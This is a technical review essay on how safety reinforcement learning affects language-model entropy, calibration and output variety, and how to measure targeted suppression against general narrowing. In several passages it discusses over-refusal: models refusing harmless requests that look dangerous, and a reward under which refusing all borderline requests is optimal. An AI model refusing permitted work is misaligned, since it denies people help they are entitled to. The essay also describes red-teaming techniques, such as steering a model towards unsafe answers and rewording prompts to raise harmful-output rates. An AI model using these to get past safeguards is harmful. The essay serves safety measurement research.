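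Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted confident errors, defined as wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95 per cent. The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in one pair. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, which accounts for part of the higher ECE. Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The exact multiples are unreliable, since the figure for Qwen3-8B was 35 in one comparison and 10 in another, but the tuned models made more confident errors in every comparison.

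An earlier paper, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found that supervised instruction tuning made LLaMA-7B less calibrated and that reinforcement learning from human preferences did no significant further harm. Supervised tuning harmed calibration most when the examples were synthetic and similar to one another, and less when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They used the same method for the reinforcement learning, which may be why it appeared harmless.

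### Stronger collapse and greater overconfidence

None of these comparisons varied entropy on its own, but Jin, Gao and colleagues did in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (November 2025, revised 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. They found that entropy fell faster inside the training domain than outside it, but this finding concerns how the model reads prompts, not its answers.

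Lower entropy went with higher accuracy on some tests and lower accuracy on others. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On five mathematics tests, it ranged from −0.15 to +0.42.

Accuracy also rose in a run where entropy fell only from 0.37 to 0.31. This run used an adjustable entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Average accuracy on the five mathematics tests rose from 20.4 to 45.4 per cent, while ordinary GRPO runs reached 44.1 to 45.0 per cent with entropy between 0.02 and 0.12. Most of the certainty that ordinary training added was therefore unnecessary for accuracy on these tests. The bonus may have slightly reduced accuracy on other tests, since the run averaged 18.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval, compared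 with 19.0 to 21.1 per cent for the ordinary runs.

Jin and colleagues compared four fixed entropy coefficients (−0.001, 0, +0.001 and +0.002), of which the negative one rewards low entropy. Before training, the model gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Entropy collapse was strongest at −0.001 and weakest at +0.002, and the four settings ranked in the same order for overconfidence. Because the researchers set the coefficient themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of finished models.

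The result is less conclusive than it looks because they judged calibration by the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers and did not report ECE. When a model samples its own answers, the average negative log-probability of its tokens is the same quantity as its average token entropy, so a fall in entropy necessarily makes the answers more probable overall. Accuracy also more than doubled, so some of that increase was justified. The narrower gap between right and wrong answers is more informative, but it may partly reflect a change in the scale of the log-probabilities. If training divided every log-probability by ten, the gap would shrink tenfold, but confidence would still rank the answers in the same order. AUROC would show whether the ranking got worse.

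The training data was all mathematics, so the result only suggests what safety RL might do. *Safety Instincts* rewarded low entropy directly, as the run with the negative coefficient did, so its method is a likely candidate for causing overconfidence. Its tests of general ability measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model is overconfident.

No published experiment appears to have measured calibration before and after safety RL alone. The nearest comparison is *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), which tracks refusals of harmful and benign prompts through supervised tuning and DPO. Refusal rates don't measure whether a model's confidence is justified.

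### Calibration of the refusal decision

Safety training acts most directly on the decision to refuse, and that decision can also be well or badly calibrated. A model's probability of refusing might accurately predict how often it refuses, which tells a developer what the model will do. To be calibrated about harm, the probability would have to match how often requests of that kind are harmful. (Some papers, such as *RISA* (2026), use "refusal calibration" for the balance between refusing too little and refusing too much, which is a different property.)

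In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put one special token before every refusal and another before every answer in supervised training of Llama-3 8B. The probability of the refusal token then serves as a confidence score, and a developer can choose the threshold above which the model refuses. The requests included unsafe ones, as well as questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

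The expected calibration error (ECE) of this score was 0.12 when measured against how often the model produced the token, and 0.27 when measured against how often the full response was a refusal. Raising the softmax temperature to 2, which makes the probabilities less extreme, reduced these errors to 0.11 and 0.23. Both measurements compare the model's probabilities with its own behaviour, so a model that confidently refused every harmless question would appear perfectly calibrated.

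Changing the threshold gives a rough idea of how the score relates to harm. When the model refused at any probability above 10 per cent, it refused 100 per cent of unsafe requests, up from 99.5 per cent, and 23 per cent of acceptable requests that resembled unacceptable ones, up from 13 per cent. Almost all the additional refusals in these two groups were therefore mistakes.

Without a special token, a researcher can add up the probabilities of a fixed list of stock refusals, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* does. But if safety training taught a model to decline in new phrases, the total could fall even though the model refused just as often.

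Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict their own refusals and then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.017 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.216 for Llama 3.1 405B, which predicted more refusals than it made. Overall, the models predicted correctly 80 to 96 per cent of the time, but only 56 to 79 per cent on requests they refused in some wordings and answered in others. Confidence is thus least reliable on these borderline requests, where a developer would most want to use it. Gondil tested only finished models, so the differences can't be attributed to safety training.

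A safety-trained model could be calibrated about facts but not about harm. Suppose reviewers judge 70 per cent of one kind of borderline request to be harmful, and the model can't tell which. If the reward is 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise, the best policy is to refuse them all. The model then refuses with certainty, although 30 per cent of the requests are harmless. This training doesn't reward its factual answers, so its confidence in them changes only through the weights that all prompts share.

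Conversely, general preference tuning might make a model overconfident about facts, while well-labelled borderline examples keep its refusal probabilities close to the true rate of harm. But the two kinds of calibration are probably not fully independent. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that some attention heads carry information about both refusal and hallucination, and that training to reduce hallucination can weaken refusals.

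Certainty about refusing is not always a fault, because a developer may want a model to refuse the same request every time, even if the request is only probably harmful. Calibration about harm matters more when another system uses the model's confidence, for example to send doubtful requests to a human reviewer.

### Rewards for calibration

If miscalibration comes from rewarding only correctness, a different reward might prevent it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward for correctness and added a second one based on agreement. For a right answer, the second reward is the share of the other samples that agree with it, and for a wrong answer it is the share that disagree. In a group of eight with five right answers and three identical wrong ones, this reward is 4/7 for each right answer and 5/7 for each wrong one. If the three wrong answers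 all differ, it is 1 for each of them. Training therefore encourages right answers to agree and wrong answers to differ, so agreement becomes a sign that an answer is right.

Yu and colleagues raised the weight on this second reward gradually, from 0.8 to 1.2. At 1.2, a single right answer among eight scores 1 in total, because nothing agrees with it, while a wrong answer unlike all the others scores 1.2. Starting with a lower weight keeps such wrong answers from scoring higher while right answers are still rare. The schedule made little difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on the training dataset ended at 0.118 with a constant weight and 0.115 with the gradual rise. The correctness reward mattered far more, since accuracy fell to about 3 per cent with the agreement reward alone.

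They trained three chat models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts to answer, and tested them on that dataset and three others. The table gives the average ECE, then the average AUROC. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt are earlier methods that train a model to state its confidence in words or numbers.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
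| None | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| Correctness only | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.206 / 0.748 |
| RLCR | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.133 / 0.802 |
| Correctness and agreement | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

The new reward gave the best result on both measures for every model, and average accuracy stayed within 2 points of what training on correctness alone achieved. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Training on correctness alone did little harm to ECE here, perhaps because earlier tuning had already made these chat models overconfident.

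The method also shows why average entropy is a poor guide to calibration. It reduces variety on questions the model gets right and increases it on questions the model gets wrong, so average entropy could rise or fall while calibration improves.

Rewarding a model for accurate stated confidence can make its calibration worse under GRPO. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the reward for each forecast is 1 minus its squared error. Near a forecast of 80 per cent, moving slightly higher gains a little reward if the event happens and loses four times as much if it doesn't. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the expected gain and loss cancel, and 80 per cent is the best forecast. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Because the event is more likely to happen than not, training then pushes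 the forecast towards 100 per cent. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identified this bias and found that forecasts stayed calibrated without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting models, also omits the division and shows that, with other outcomes, dividing can also flatten forecasts or shift them between options.

Other repairs change the later stages of training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applied supervised tuning to Qwen3 models already trained with reinforcement learning, using the models' own correct reasoning on some tasks. This gave an average ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.135 after more reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues limited how far DPO can widen the gap between answers. This produced up to 35 per cent fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, with a separate target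 for each. Swapping the targets raised a 30-billion-parameter model's ECE by 0.12 to 0.15 on three tests outside the training domain. Even after such training, stated confidence often clusters around a few values, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

These methods all target questions with checkable answers, and the agreement reward would be hard to use in safety RL. A factual question usually has one right answer, but a harmful request has many safe responses. Rewarding safe responses for agreeing would push the model towards a single refusal, a general narrowing that a developer might want to avoid. When every sampled response is harmful, the same reward would favour harmful responses that differ from one another, much like the unsafe diversification that Chen and colleagues described. A developer could group responses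 only by whether they refuse or comply, which would preserve the variety of refusals. But all harmful responses would then count as the same answer, so training could no longer make them more varied.

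## Measurements that separate targeted suppression from general narrowing

Separating targeted suppression from general narrowing takes several measurements, because each covers only part of what safety training can change. All of them should compare the safety-trained model with the reference model, because comparing it with the base model would also include the effects of instruction tuning.

| Question | Measurement | Cost | How it can mislead |
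|---|---|---|---|
| Did entropy fall more on harmful prompts than on others? | Difference of differences in policy entropy | Very low | Absolute and relative falls can disagree |
| Does the model refuse more often, or in fewer ways? | Separate entropies for the choice to comply and for each kind of response | Many samples per prompt and a judge | Compliant answers may be too rare to measure |
| Do its answers have fewer meanings? | Semantic entropy | Ten or more samples per prompt, plus grouping | The grouping method affects the result |
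| Where in the response did the model change? | KL divergence by token position | Both checkpoints process every response | The choice of text affects the result |
| Did certainty rise at a few points or throughout? | Entropy trajectory | Very low | Thresholds need tuning, and long responses score higher |
| Are rare harmful answers rarer? | Importance sampling and forecasting | Hundreds to thousands of samples per prompt | Judges make errors, and rewording a prompt changes the estimate |
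| Is useful variety intact? | Quality-filtered diversity and Pass@k | Many samples and a way to grade them | Better quality can hide lost variety |
| Is confidence justified? | ECE and AUROC | Questions with known answers | Calibration on facts says little about refusals |
| Do responses still depend on the prompt? | Mutual information | The model scores each response against many prompts | A good stock refusal also lowers it |

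### Entropy on matched prompts

The easiest test to run compares entropy on four sets of prompts, which are harmful, borderline, ordinary and creative. A matched group might include questions about how to break into a neighbour's house, how to get into one's own house without a key, and how to choose a front-door lock, along with a request for a short story about a locksmith. Targeted suppression should lower entropy only on the harmful prompts, while general narrowing should lower it on all four sets.

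A difference of differences compares the change on harmful prompts with the change on harmless ones:

D = (H_after − H_before)_harmful − (H_after − H_before)_harmless

A negative D means entropy fell further on harmful prompts. The relative version replaces each H with its logarithm, so it compares the shares of entropy that remain. Jia and colleagues' published figures for AttaQ and AIME24 show how much the choice between the absolute and relative versions matters.

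| Training | D in bits | Entropy kept on AttaQ | Entropy kept on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety RL | −0.03 | 38% | 96% |
| Supervised training | +0.27 | 50% | 88% |

In supervised training, entropy fell more on mathematics when measured in bits, but more on harmful prompts when measured as a percentage of its starting level. This can happen because AIME24 started with thirteen times as much entropy as AttaQ. If both sets start at the same level, the one with the larger drop in bits always has the larger percentage drop, so researchers should match prompts on starting entropy as well as on subject and length. Some prompts will appear to match only by chance, so researchers should use one set of samples to choose the prompts and another to measure them.

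### Separating refusal from wording

The chain rule splits policy entropy into the choice between complying and refusing and the variety within each kind of response. To estimate the parts, a researcher samples perhaps 100 responses to each prompt, has a judge label them, and computes the share p(k) of each kind. The entropy within kind k is then

H(response | k) = average of −log p(y) over responses of kind k + log p(k)

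Suppose half the responses to a prompt are refusals, and −log₂ p(y) averages 30 bits across those refusals. One of those bits reflects the choice to refuse, and the other 29 measure the variety among refusals. Targeted suppression should leave the 29 bits unchanged, while general narrowing should reduce them.

The entropy of the choice to refuse or comply has to be calculated separately for each prompt. If a model always refuses half the prompts and always complies with the other half, this entropy is zero for every prompt, but pooling the responses would give 1 bit.

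Successful safety training makes the variety of compliant answers harder to estimate. At 1 per cent compliance, 100 samples contain about one compliant answer, which is far too few. Labelling errors also matter more when compliance is rare. If the judge mislabels 2 per cent of refusals as compliance, apparent compliance rises from 1 to 3 per cent, and the entropy of the choice between complying and refusing rises from 0.08 to 0.19 bits.

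### Semantic entropy

A model can have many ways of wording a refusal and still offer only one idea. Semantic entropy counts ideas. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, computed it for mathematics problems in three steps:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt at temperature 1.
2. Group responses that mean the same thing. In mathematics, these are the responses with the same final answer.
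3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute their entropy, −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the rescaled total for group C.

The third step needs changing for safety, because refusals are often much shorter than other safe answers. At 0.5 bits per token, a typical 20-token refusal has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, while a typical 200-token explanation has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The refusal would dominate the calculation even if the model refused half the time and explained half the time. Using the share of samples in each group avoids this.

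The second step is harder, because a safe response has no final answer to compare. A researcher can group responses that imply each other or that have similar meaning vectors. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from an aligned chat model. When Liu grouped the answers by shared wording, all ten fell into one group for 40 per cent of questions. With vectors, the figure was 79 per cent. Two vector models with the same similarity threshold gave 78 and 92 per cent. These differences between methods are larger than many plausible effects of training.

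Using the same method before and after training removes only part of the problem. If safety RL teaches a model to open every refusal with the same apology, the vectors may move closer together even though the advice that follows is as varied as before. Removing stock openings before grouping would help, as would checking the groups against human judgements. Sample size also limits semantic entropy to a maximum of about 3.3 bits for ten responses.

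### KL divergence by position

Entropy can stay level while a model reverses its decision. If the chance of opening with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" rises from 10 to 90 per cent, token entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence from the reference model is 2.5 bits. At position t in a text, it is

KL_t = Σ p_after(v) log [p_after(v) / p_before(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Both models process the same text, and the researcher averages KL_t over all the responses that are at least t tokens long.

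In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the token-by-token divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers from another model. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They suggest that reinforcement learning contributes to this pattern because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples a harmful continuation, so training has little to penalise in later tokens. But the chat versions had also learned to hold a conversation, which probably accounts for some of the early divergence.

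Sun and colleagues found a different pattern after a short supervised stage and safety RL. Divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones, which is consistent with targeted suppression, but the trained model also refused far more harmless requests that look dangerous. Serious over-refusal can therefore occur even when divergence on general prompts is low, so divergence on borderline prompts needs to be plotted separately.

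Response length can distort these curves. If most refusals end by token 50, the average at token 200 includes only the minority of responses that continued. Reporting how many responses remain at each position would show where this happens.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) used Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which averages the two models' KL divergences from the mean of their distributions. It can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate the average across positions. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, which often happens when software keeps only the most likely tokens.

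The team compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions with one training recipe and 98 per cent with another. It was highest at the start of responses and rose slightly again near the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found that, across several kinds of task, reinforcement learning on mathematics caused smaller shifts than supervised training did.

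Changing a few tokens can still have large effects. When the Qwen team let the trained model choose a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's responses, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Letting the base model choose a similarly small number of tokens in the trained model's responses removed the gain. The same swap would be useful in safety RL. If swapping a few tokens at the start of a harmful branch accounts for the whole rise in refusals, any divergence elsewhere did not contribute to safety and may be general narrowing.

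### Entropy trajectories

An average also discards the order in which a model becomes certain or uncertain. Four tokens with entropies of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same mean as four with 0, 0, 2 and 0, but only the second sequence contains a real choice. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, keep this information by scoring the whole sequence, which they call the entropy trajectory. The score, the Entropy Dynamics Instability Score, uses two counts:

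- S_burst is the number of positions from which entropy rises by more than a threshold over the next w tokens.
- S_rebound is the number of positions where entropy exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a second threshold.

The score is the average of the two counts, increased when entropy varies widely:

EDIS = ½ (S_burst + S_rebound) × (1 + Var(H))

With w = 1 and both thresholds at 1, the flat sequence above scores 0. The other sequence has one burst, one rebound and a variance of 0.75, so it scores 1.75.

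Zhu and colleagues tested EDIS on 26,356 answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Wrong answers tended to have less stable trajectories. When a random right answer was paired with a random wrong one, the right answer had the lower EDIS score 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for mean entropy. Of the tenth of answers with the lowest EDIS scores, 91 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent of the tenth selected by mean entropy.

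S_rebound would probably transfer poorly to safety. It adds up events without dividing by length, so a one-sentence refusal scores low almost automatically. Most responses also contain a nearly certain token early on, after which the score only counts high-entropy tokens. The thresholds need adjusting for each model, and Zhu and colleagues tested the score only on mathematics.

The underlying entropy trajectories are more promising. A researcher could run the reference model and the safety-trained model over the same text and subtract one trajectory from the other. Targeted suppression should lower entropy at the few points where a harmful branch could begin, while general narrowing should lower it throughout, including at choices between two safe continuations. A person would still have to read the text at each drop to see which kind of choice had disappeared.

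### Rare harmful answers

Closing harmful branches should make harmful answers rarer, including those too rare to affect entropy. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began studying how to estimate such probabilities. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Measuring them took about 4.3 billion samples, while each method tested could run the model only about 65,000 times.

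Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common, then corrects for the change. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and estimates the probability from its tail, without needing an input that produces the output. Both methods beat random sampling. Importance sampling usually did better of the two, but it gives an estimate of zero when it finds no input that triggers the output.

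*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses those zeros. Its method approaches the rare event through intermediate levels and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before, so six steps of 1 in 10 give 1 in a million. The paper also introduces a scoring rule that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user set the penalty for underestimates. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised roughly equally, the method did best on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, an older extrapolation method could score better because it tends to overestimate. That bias may suit a safety audit, but it could hide or exaggerate an improvement in a before-and-after comparison.

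Angell and colleagues moved from single tokens to whole responses. They fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random samples are harmful. To produce enough harmful samples, they steer the model towards unsafe answers by adding a vector to its internal state. In some settings they steer only the first tokens and let the original model finish. The estimate from n samples is

(1/n) Σ [p(y) / q(y)] h(y)

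Here p(y) is the response's probability under the original model, q(y) is its probability under the steered one, and h(y) is 1 if a judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the steered model writes a thousand times as often as the original does counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the estimates mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts related methods from statistical physics.

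Importance sampling could also supply enough compliant answers to measure how varied they are. But safety RL may change which harmful answers a model gives, so researchers should tune the steering separately for each checkpoint. Otherwise the sampling could miss a new kind of harmful answer, and the model could appear to have improved when it hasn't.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how the prompt is worded. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to break the safeguards, and the worst version raised the chance to 19 per cent. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires several wordings of each request.

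*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by researchers at Anthropic, addresses the risk from untested prompts. The method measures each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and forecasts the highest p in a much larger set of prompts. To do this, it fits a straight line to the ten highest values of −log(−log p), plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts.

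Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6, and each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by the same factor. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Because it relies on only ten values, an unusual test set can distort its forecasts. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword,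 which takes less computation than judging sampled responses but can miss harm that is worded differently.

Comparing these estimates for individual prompts can help separate the two readings. Targeted suppression should lower both high and low compliance rates. If general narrowing acts like a lower temperature and multiplies the log-odds of complying by 1.5, a compliance rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.1 per cent, but a rate of 90 per cent rises to 96 per cent.

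### An experiment that could decide the matter

Testing whether a safety run's reward caused the change requires several runs from the same starting model that differ only in the reward, because no measurement of a single run can show this. A suitable model would comply with perhaps 30 per cent of harmful requests, which gives GRPO both safe and unsafe responses to compare. Every run would use the same algorithm, settings and mix of harmful, borderline, ordinary and creative prompts.

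| Arm | Reward | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 for refusing harm or helping with a harmless request, otherwise 0 | The treatment itself |
| Shuffled | The safety scores, randomly reassigned among responses to the same prompt | Sampling noise, clipping and other side effects of the updates |
| Neutral | 1 for a harmless feature, such as ending with a question, otherwise 0 | The effect of optimising any consistent reward |

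A pass-or-fail reward keeps differences in style from affecting the result. At the start of training, the neutral feature should be about as common as passing responses are in the safety arm, because the model learns most under GRPO when passes and failures are mixed.

Researchers should also compare the arms after equal drift, since a model that has moved further from its starting point may have narrowed more for that reason alone. They could save checkpoints often and choose those with the same whole-response KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over the training prompts. If the starting model complied with 30 per cent of harmful requests, removing only those answers would produce a divergence of 0.36 nats on each harmful prompt. With half the prompts harmful, the average would be 0.18 nats, which is a sensible target. The shuffled arm may take many more steps to reach it, because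 random scores push in no consistent direction, so researchers should also compare the arms after equal numbers of steps.

Each arm needs several random seeds. If entropy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03 bits, five seeds per arm would give a standard error of about 0.02 bits for the difference between two arms. A gap of 0.03 bits, like the one between AttaQ and AIME24, would be inconclusive. Comparing seeds can also show why refusals narrow. If each run settles on a different refusal, chance during sampling is the likely cause. If every run settles on the same one, the starting model's preferences or the reward probably favoured it.

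The full set of measurements would be run on the starting model and every final checkpoint. With 250 prompts of each kind and 50 samples per prompt, each checkpoint would require 50,000 responses. Three arms with five seeds each, plus the starting model, would require 800,000. Estimating how often rare harmful answers occur would require more.

| Measurement | Prediction of targeted suppression | Prediction of general narrowing |
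|---|---|---|
| Entropy by kind of prompt | Falls only on harmful prompts | Falls on all four kinds |
| Choice to comply or refuse | Moves towards refusal on harmful prompts only | Becomes more certain in whichever direction it already leaned |
| Entropy within refusals | Stays level | Falls |
| Semantic entropy of harmless answers | Stays level | Falls, most visibly on creative prompts |
| KL divergence by position | High where harmful branches begin, near zero on harmless prompts | Spread across positions and kinds of prompt |
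| Entropy trajectory | Drops at a few choices | Drops throughout |
| Rare harmful answers | Become rarer on every harmful prompt | Become rarer where the model mostly refused, commoner where it mostly complied |
| Quality-filtered diversity and Pass@k | Stay level | Fall, especially Pass@k at large k |
| Calibration on factual questions | Stays level | Shifts towards overconfidence |
| Mutual information between prompt and the choice to comply | Rises as the model separates harmful from harmless requests | Stays level or falls |

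Comparing the arms would show what caused any narrowing. If the safety and neutral arms lost the same amount of variety on harmless prompts, the cause would be optimising a reward, whatever the reward was for. If the shuffled arm also lost that much, the training algorithm alone would be enough to cause the loss. A loss found only in the safety arm would point to the safety reward.

If the third reading is right and token entropy cannot distinguish targeted suppression from general narrowing, it should fall by similar amounts in some checkpoints that differ sharply in refusals, semantic variety and rare harmful answers. If it instead ranked the checkpoints much as the other measurements did, across all arms and seeds, developers would have good reason to keep using it as a substitute for them, since it takes little compute.

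A statistically insignificant change in variety would not show that suppression was targeted. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, such as 5 per cent of semantic diversity, and check whether the results rule out a loss that large.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

Outside researchers cannot run this comparison on closed commercial models, because it needs token probabilities from the checkpoint just before safety training, so they depend on what developers publish. System cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, mainly describe tests of the finished model. Angell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour before release. Such tests can find harmful answers that the model still gives, but they cannot show whether training has made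 its harmless answers less varied.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that calibration was clearly worse after post-training than before it. The comparison covered all the training that followed pretraining, so it can't show how much the safety stage contributed. OpenAI's later paper on safe completions compared two models that differed only in their safety training, but it measured safety and helpfulness rather than entropy.

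Anthropic's forecasting research included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, so the company had elicitation probabilities from before and after post-training. The main results, however, concern the accuracy of the forecasts. None of these documents includes measurements of all three of entropy, diversity and calibration before and after a safety stage.

The Qwen team's work on mathematics shows that a large developer can measure and publish token-level changes in a 32-billion-parameter model. A laboratory could do the same for safety RL without releasing any weights. It would need to publish the compliance rate, the entropy within refusals, the semantic entropy of harmless answers and the calibration error, each measured on the same prompts immediately before and after the safety stage.
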